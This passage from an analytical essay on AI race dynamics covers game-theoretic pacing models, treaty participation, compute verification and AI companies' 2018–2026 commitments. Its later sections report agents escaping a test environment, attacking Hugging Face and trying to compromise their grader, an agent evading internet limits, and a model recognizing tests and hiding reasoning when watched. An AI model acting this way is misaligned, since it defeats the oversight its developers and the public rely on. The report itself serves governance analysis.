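| Leader paces until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader paces until the rival catches up, then both pace | 0.370 |

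The leader slows down in both of the last two rows. This leaves it slightly worse off than racing if it expects the rival to keep racing, but clearly better off if it expects the rival to start pacing once they are level. The firms can therefore escape this race without any change in payoffs, but only if each expects the other to pace. One firm can't create that expectation by slowing down alone if its rival is sure to keep racing.

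If the effective hazard were 1.2 instead of 0.9, the slowdown would be worth more than racing immediately, even against a rival that always raced (about 0.322 compared with 0.313). A firm level with its rival would still gain nothing by slowing down alone, because the rival would take the lead and the danger would be the same.

The pacing plan is hard on the leader, which has to let its rival catch up. In the example, a leader at the threshold does better by racing forever than by waiting if its lead is more than about 0.29. A lead of that size gives it about 2.4 times its rival's profits. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a large gap can prevent a bargain. A government that sees its country's lead as a matter of national security would probably refuse to wait even with a smaller lead.

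Firms can also pause too late. If they are tied but 0.2 above the threshold, they have to pause for 0.4 units of time before safety catches up, with a 23 per cent chance of disaster in the meantime. If they are more than about 0.65 above the threshold, they would rather race forever than pause.

### What moves the cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all favor pacing. Their formulas show how much each matters in the example:

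| Version of the example | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Effective hazard | Is pacing an equilibrium? | Is racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety speed 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Discount rate 2 instead of 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 | Yes | No |
| Hazard rises a third as fast | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.39 | No | Yes |

Faster safety progress favors restraint overall because it lets pacing firms grow almost as fast as racing ones. This outweighs any encouragement to race that might come from racing being less dangerous. Patience matters because the worst danger comes late in a race, and impatient firms give it little weight.

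But better safety research cannot always rule out racing. In the original example, the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit above the threshold. If it rose by less than 4, racing would remain an equilibrium even if safety advanced at almost full speed.

Firms can be trapped over a wide range of values. With the rest of the original example unchanged, both plans are equilibria when the hazard rises by about 2.9 to 7.5 per unit. Evidence that the danger is somewhat greater than the firms thought might therefore not change what they do.

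### Threats, turns and the limits of self-enforcement

So far each firm has responded only to the current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the full history, so they can use the grim trigger again. Both firms pace along the threshold, and if either departs from it, both race forever. If the hazard never rises above a limit, then for a wide class of profit functions this strategy sustains pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every point along the way. With the profit function above, this condition gives the lower cutoff again.

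In this version of the model, the threat works even if the players are not as patient as case A required. A rival sees a breach immediately and can respond just as quickly, so a cheater has no round in which to gain the 14 points.

A self-enforcing arrangement is not necessarily safe. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the firms are patient enough, taking turns at risky development can be an equilibrium in which both earn more than they would by pacing. Two companies that had learned to cooperate might choose this over pacing, which would put the public at risk.

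At the other extreme, if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every equilibrium, whatever threats or promises their strategies contain.

### Hidden models

Companies test and use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not see a breach for months. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. In their setup, only deployed models earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead that its rival can never close, because once the rival finds out, it can go no faster than full speed, and the first firm is also going at full speed.

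Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and at or above the upper cutoff it can last at any lag. Between them, pacing lasts only if the lag does not exceed a maximum. This part of the result requires a hazard with a ceiling, so it does not cover the example above, where the hazard keeps rising. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other values unchanged, the maximum lag is about 0.61 units of time, and with a hazard of 0.6 it is about 0.09. Firms therefore need the fastest disclosure when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile.

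These units are not calendar time. If one unit were a year, 0.61 would be about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 would mean the firms valued next year's profits at only 5 per cent of this year's. More patient firms could tolerate a longer lag.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator embedded in the company. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could also break up an agreement to stop. Here, the firms are already pacing and can speed up again at any time, so faster news only makes cheating less profitable. The burden inspection places on firms is a separate problem.

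### Which assumptions matter most

In the model, a firm can pull ahead and earn much more than its rival, but it never wins outright, and the rival can always keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore show that restraint can last in a race that continues until a disaster happens, but they do not answer the objection about a breakout.

The firms also have to agree about the danger. Suppose one firm accepts the figures in the original example and the other thinks the hazard rises only a third as fast. The second firm puts the effective hazard at 0.39, below the lower cutoff, so it prefers racing to lasting mutual pacing. The first firm may be right about the danger and willing to pace, but the second won't join it. They would also have to agree on where the threshold is, which is hard because nobody has a scale for comparing AI capability with the state of safety research.

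The model also has only two firms. As in *Racing to Ruin*, a third firm that kept racing would leave all three in danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, suggests that dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

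Under the profit function, each step forward raises a firm's profit by the same percentage, however advanced the firm already is. If customers stopped paying much for extra capability, a firm would gain less by racing, so pacing would be easier to sustain. If one more step let a firm take over the whole market, pacing would be harder to sustain. The grim trigger result allows for many such cases, but its condition has to hold at every future level of capability. An agreement that suits both firms today could therefore fail later, if the next step is worth more.

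Finally, safety in the model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Real companies do much of the safety research themselves, so they could move the threshold faster by putting more resources into that research. In the original example, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to about 0.66 would be enough to end the racing equilibrium. One firm might achieve that alone by paying for safety research and publishing it, even if it could not end the race by slowing down unilaterally.

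## Getting parties to join, stay and prove compliance

If restraint is not self-enforcing, the parties need an agreement that changes their payoffs, and they have to choose to join it. No one can compel a state to sign a treaty, or a company to sign a pledge unless there is a law requiring it. A party may therefore do best by staying out while the others sign.

According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome by bargaining. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that each person first decides alone whether to take part, and that only those who take part can bargain. In their model of a public good, outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

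### Five labs and a shared benefit

Suppose five labs are racing. A lab that holds back loses 10, but its restraint makes the world safer, which is worth 4 to each of the five labs, including itself. The payoffs depend on how many labs hold back:

| Labs holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each lab still racing | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
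| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

The five labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that holds back gives up 10 and gets back only 4, so each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do.

Three labs can still form a stable group. If one of them left, the other two would lose 2 each by carrying on, so they would go back to racing and the lab that left would get 0 instead of 2. Neither of the two labs outside the group has a reason to join, because joining would reduce its payoff from 12 to 6.

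Every lab would rather be outside the group that holds back than in it. Suppose five labs decide independently whether to come to the negotiations, and those that come hold back if there are at least three of them. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, each comes with a probability of about 31 per cent, and three or more come only about 18 per cent of the time.

The stable group is the smallest one whose members gain anything. Here that is three labs, the first whole number above 10 ÷ 4. If restraint cost 18 instead of 10, members would gain only if all five labs took part, so full membership would be stable, but each lab would gain only 2. If restraint cost 6, the stable group would shrink to two labs, even though each lab would gain 14 from full membership. In this example, labs can sustain full cooperation without help only when they gain little from it.

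The economist Scott Barrett developed this line of reasoning for environmental treaties, which no third party can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate. In both, treaties do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries share the resource. Likewise, if the example had fifty labs with the same costs and benefits, the stable group would still have three members, and the other forty-seven labs would go on racing.

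*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, but 200 can manage it for others. A race between a handful of leading AI developers is therefore easier to settle than one between fifty, though having few parties doesn't guarantee a settlement.

### Keeping all five labs in

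If all five labs hold back, each gets 10, but a lab that leaves while the other four stay gets 16. Keeping all five labs in therefore requires an expected penalty for leaving of more than 6.

The labs could instead agree that the deal holds only if all five join, as in an assurance contract. A lab that stayed out would then get 0, rather than the 10 it would get by joining. But the other four would still gain 6 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the clause. If they did, the lab that stayed out would get 16. A lab therefore does better to stay out if it thinks the probability of this is above 62.5 per cent, because 16 × 0.625 is 10. The group of three does not have this problem, because its two remaining members would lose by carrying on after one left.

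Everyone can see when a lab leaves openly, but monitors have to detect a lab that stays in and races secretly. In case A of the two-lab example, the expected penalty has to be more than 14, so if monitors catch half of all breaches, the penalty itself has to be more than 28. If the most a lab could pay were 35, monitors would have to catch more than 40 per cent of breaches.

A penalty written into an agreement binds only those who sign it. It can stop members from leaving or cheating, but it gives outsiders another reason to stay out. To bring outsiders in, members need a benefit they can give one another and withhold from everyone else.

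Excluding non-members from an agreement's benefits does not always get them to join. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, extend Dixit and Olson's argument to goods from which members can exclude others, and still find inefficient outcomes. Some people gain by staying out while the others provide the good, then negotiating for access. If the members of an AI agreement shared safety research or computing power, a lab might keep racing and ask to be let in later. To prevent this, the members would need to penalize late entry or refuse it.

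### How the Montreal Protocol did it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member state eventually joined the treaty, far more than the simple theory of free riding predicts. According to Gan's summary, Barrett argued in a 2003 book that environmental treaties work when their own terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol had three such terms.

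The treaty took effect only once at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. This meant no country had to start making cuts while most of the market was outside the treaty.

Members also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. The five-lab example shows why such a boycott works best together with a threshold. If each member's boycott reduces an outsider's payoff by 2.5, an outsider facing two members stays out, because it gets 8 − 5 = 3 by doing so and only 2 by joining. It joins if there are already three members, because it then gets 6 rather than 4.5, or if there are four, because it gets 10 rather than 6. A treaty that takes effect with three members therefore grows to include all five labs, and none then wants to leave. However,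 the treaty may never reach three members if no lab expects the others to sign.

A boycott is credible only if members are willing to carry it out. The trade ban took some customers away from chemical companies in member countries, but it also protected those companies from competitors who could go on selling CFCs.

As a third term, the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterward. Such payments can bring in a party for whom restraint is unusually expensive. If holding back cost the fifth lab 17 instead of 10, it would get 3 by joining the other four and 16 by staying out. If the other four each paid it 3.5, it would get 17 by joining, and each of them would get 6.5, more than the 6 they would each get if it stayed out.

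The ozone problem was also much easier economically than an AI race. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain many times what it spent on phasing out CFCs, even if it acted alone. Restraint was therefore close to a dominant strategy for the largest consumer, as in case C. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and giving up CFCs did not make any country weaker than its rivals. A leading AI developer that stops gives up what it is competing for and has nothing comparable to sell instead.

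The trade measures would carry over to AI in part, because a few companies supply almost all advanced AI chips and their governments could deny them to countries outside an agreement. But the United States already restricts exports of these chips to China, so China has less to lose from a boycott. An offer to relax the controls may persuade it more than the threat of a boycott would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if exporters could verify how buyers used their chips, governments could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules, and American companies could earn more.

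Compliance with the ozone treaty was also easier to monitor than compliance with an AI agreement would be. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of one banned CFC than it should have, and others traced much of the excess to eastern China. Inspectors trying to find a secret AI project would have to look for its chips, buildings and people.

### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and they must establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in hidden data centers or in known ones.

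Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine where enforcement would break down first. They think monitors can keep track of new chips because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They also think inspectors can control a declared site, because as a last resort they can cut its power. However, they assess only technical feasibility, and a government might find the political and commercial consequences of a shutdown unacceptable.

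Existing chips in hidden places are the weak point in verifying compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It found the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Governments with spies and access to sales records could find more.

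Satellites can reliably spot a data center that uses more than 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Baker and colleagues want to verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the smallest of these could fall below the satellites' limit. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, more dangerous projects will fall below it. A developer might also spread one project across several small, linked sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in such distributed training makes it risky to exempt small clusters from monitoring.

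### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can already count the chips at a declared site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use, but inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot show what happens between visits. Inspectors need instruments to monitor a site continuously.

One possible way to check compliance is to put a power meter on the cable that supplies a data center. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm even when its speed drifts. The method comes from sonar, where operators track a faint tone that changes pitch.

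In simulations, their method recognized at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a meter checked every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day, so it makes sense to combine readings. Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid the training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. But over a whole day, the method caught at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to reach the same result.

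These figures come from simulated power data, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center with many chips. The meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off, and training without a regular cycle would need a different test.

A second approach records what goes in and out of a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores a time-stamped fingerprint of all this traffic. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that identifies a piece of data without revealing it. If inspectors later ask, the operator has to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not help with undeclared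 sites.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers both sides trust and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines this with taps on the network cables inside the data center. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot of this kind on a single rack of Nvidia chips, but an agreement between major powers would have to cover sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

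Chip monitoring does not reveal a better algorithm worked out on a whiteboard, so verifying limits on research would also require monitoring people and organizations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organizations whose work is especially risky. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

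None of these methods has to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a member of an agreement wants to keep its cheating secret, so a high enough chance of exposure can deter it. Several weak methods can together provide that chance. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each caught only 20 per cent of breaches, together they would catch about 74 per cent. The penalty needed in case A would then fall to about 19.

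Baker and colleagues expect, however, that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers substantially improve them. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), rules on AI development in data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

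### When inspection is itself a danger

Even perfect instruments would not help if a party refused to let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such refusal is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting side could use what it learns to attack or win an arms race. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions.

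Without this trade-off, states in Coe and Vaynman's model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A state could open itself completely, so that its rival would see any cheating at once. The rival would then be no worse off than with no agreement, and both would save the cost of arming in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman reason that if arms control is rare, openness itself must have drawbacks.

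Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid the programs. That office also protected him, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the more common explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

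Other cases show that a deal is easier when parties can check compliance without exposing other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s, American negotiators first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead let inspectors watch one factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

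Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on these cases, which they picked for that purpose and which cover some of the largest arms races in history. The cases are good evidence that the trade-off can prevent a deal, but they cannot show how often it does.

AI has most of the features that make the trade-off severe. The same chips serve civilian and military purposes, and a data center may hold a company's best models next to an intelligence agency's files. An inspector with full access could steal the models. A government considering sabotage would also learn which buildings to attack and where their power comes from.

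Methods that reveal little are therefore more attractive than their accuracy alone would suggest. A power meter outside the building works much like the missile sensor, since it can show that a training run is probably under way without revealing what the model is. Traffic fingerprints also hide the data until there is a reason to check it. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party as the inspector, but each side would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated it, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

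### How long a pause can last

An agreement that works at first may stop working later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between the two countries described earlier, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their systems more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. But their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months.

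A country that starts a secret program later in the pause therefore has more chips for it and can catch up with the paused leader faster. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The leader has that long to discover the breach and respond, so its time to react shrinks even if neither country makes visible progress.

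Gan works through one example with assumed values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8, and pausing costs it 0.2. Each country's payoffs are then:

- 2.5 if both pause (0.9 × 3 − 0.2)
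- 1.0 if both race (0.6 × 3 − 0.8)
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time (0.8 × 5 − 0.8)
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances (0.8 × 1 − 0.2)

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitors expose a secret program in time, the other country restarts its own, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't caught and loses 1.5 if it is, so a 32 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter it.

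The countries have to achieve that 32 per cent within a shrinking period, so they need more and more monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.46 after 18 months and 1.80 after 24. But the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing. After month 18.9, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and neither country would agree to another round.

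Halving the price of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, too late for a secret program to catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the price would bring the cost of monitoring to 1.72 from the first day, so the pause could never begin.

Safety research can also make the agreement last longer. If the follower matches the leader's safety research while both comply, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk during a 36-month pause by 32 per cent, which would reduce the assumed 10 per cent risk to 6.8 per cent. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. Both countries would have to verify the safety work too, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

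### How much depends on the assumptions

The general point is more robust than the dates. As long as computing power grows and the two countries' capabilities stay frozen, a secret program gets faster. How soon this ends the agreement depends on inputs that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Each row below changes one input:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
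|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| A secret program by the leader also speeds up, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

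The stakes matter because a country that expects to do worse in a race gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out of an agreement.

The risk figures matter just as much. The example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80 per cent in Gan's own simulations. With that figure and the simulated 2.3 per cent for a full mutual pause, the leader would at first rather wait than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Cooperation becomes possible only in month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, and ends in month 10.4.

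The game also treats a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, a follower that broke out at the start would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would finish first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

Although a 32 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, a government that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Gan's figure covers only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the secrets a country exposes, which Coe and Vaynman consider the larger obstacle.

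Negotiators can still plan for the shrinking response time. An inspection system that takes ten months to uncover a secret program is fast enough at the start of Gan's pause, but too slow a year later. A treaty could require faster detection each year, or schedule development to restart before the response time runs out. It could also limit new chips. In the model, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if both countries froze their stock of chips. A freeze at the start would also make the response time longer than 12 months, because the 12-month figure assumes that the follower's computing power keeps growing while it catches up. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip production one of the easier things to control.

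The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* shows how much such terms might matter. It proposes that the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. That pause would last more than three times as long as cooperation does in Gan's main example.

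## Applying the tests to AI companies' commitments

AI companies have promised restraint since 2018, and some of them practiced it in 2026. For each promise or pause, the table shows whom it bound, on what condition, whether rivals could check it, whether the company could undo it, and what rivals did.

| Commitment | Whom it bound | Condition | Could rivals check? | Could the company undo it? | What rivals did |
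|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | OpenAI | A careful rival is close to AGI | No, OpenAI judges the condition | Yes | Had nothing to respond to |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Anthropic | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Partly, from its reports | Yes, and it did in 2026 | Published similar policies |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Risks pass a limit that each company sets | Partly, from published frameworks | Yes | Signed together |
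| Davos remarks, January 2026 | Nobody | Every competitor pauses | – | – | No joint pause followed |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | OpenAI | Its own safety problems | Only from its statements | Within weeks | Kept releasing models |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None | Partly, from evaluators' reports | Yes | OpenAI matched the pledge within days |
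| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None | Only if auditors publish | Yes | Signed together |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Its own view of its safety work | Only from its statements | Yes | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

### Promises from 2018 to 2025

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This is restraint by a follower, which could give the leader more time to be careful. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so no rival can count on its help. Karpf judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing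 with it.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company said that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

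That is the argument for staying in a prisoner's dilemma, and it may be correct. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read an early draft of the new policy and worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The change also makes any later promise by Anthropic less credible, because rivals have seen it withdraw one.

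OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI may now relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This makes OpenAI's behavior conditional on its rivals', but only in the direction of less caution, since it doesn't promise to do more if they do more.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were joint in form. Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. However, each company sets its own levels, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wrote that companies' "if-then" commitments were often vague and explicitly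 preliminary. He defended this as a way to learn quickly, much as companies improve an early version of a product. That is a good reason to publish rough policies, but rivals can't rely on commitments that a company expects to revise.

### Offers to stop if everyone else does

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei spoke about pausing if every competitor did. Neither offered to pause first, so both could keep racing without breaking their word.

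Anthropic returned to the idea on 4 June in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

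Anthropic could have made the offer more useful by naming the companies whose participation it needed, defining a pause, and saying what evidence it would accept. Rivals would then have known what they had to do to hold Anthropic to its word.

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the passage that Reece (2026) quotes, they wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. They could not bind their employers, and they asked only for the option to slow down. But the letter showed managers at each company that some of their competitors' staff wanted the same thing, which matters in a stag hunt because each player's willingness to cooperate depends on whether it expects the others to cooperate.

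### Pauses to fix a company's own problems

The pauses that followed in the summer had a different purpose. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their test environment. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

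OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it began releasing its new model, Astra. Rodriguez reports that outside testers had told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognized about half of the tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it.

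Later that month an agent in another training run got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic, which had similar but less severe incidents, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A company would have reason to make these repairs even if it had no rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic did not ask competitors to pause in return, and they planned to resume once they had fixed the problem. We therefore can't treat these pauses as failed attempts to end the race.

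OpenAI and Anthropic have given some information about what a company loses by stopping. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If rivals believe these claims, they will be less willing to pause.

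The accident may have influenced rivals more than the pause did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to them. Such evidence can turn case A into case B.

### The September essay and the evaluators

Amodei published the essay on 12 September. He wanted companies to slow down without halting training altogether, and argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

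1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support because parts of it were "legally challenging". This division makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company can let evaluators in without falling behind its competitors, but falls behind if it slows down alone.

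Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is the clearest case in the record of one company matching another's move. As in the exchanges between Kennedy and Khrushchev, neither side had to give up much.

Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends this approach and compares it to the way drug companies develop risky compounds but test them before sale. Slower releases would help against misuse by customers, but they would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which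 came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

The value of the evaluators depends on who controls them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He expects that evaluators, sitting beside much better paid Anthropic employees, will end up applying for jobs there. He also quotes another critic who complains that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, in practice, the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

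These are good reasons to make access a legal requirement, but the outsiders have already produced useful evidence. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR reported that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A rival could not have learned this from Anthropic's promises. If METR repeated the review every few months at several companies, each company would have some evidence of whether the others were slowing down.

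### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on each company's board. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses the commitment as close to no regulation because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

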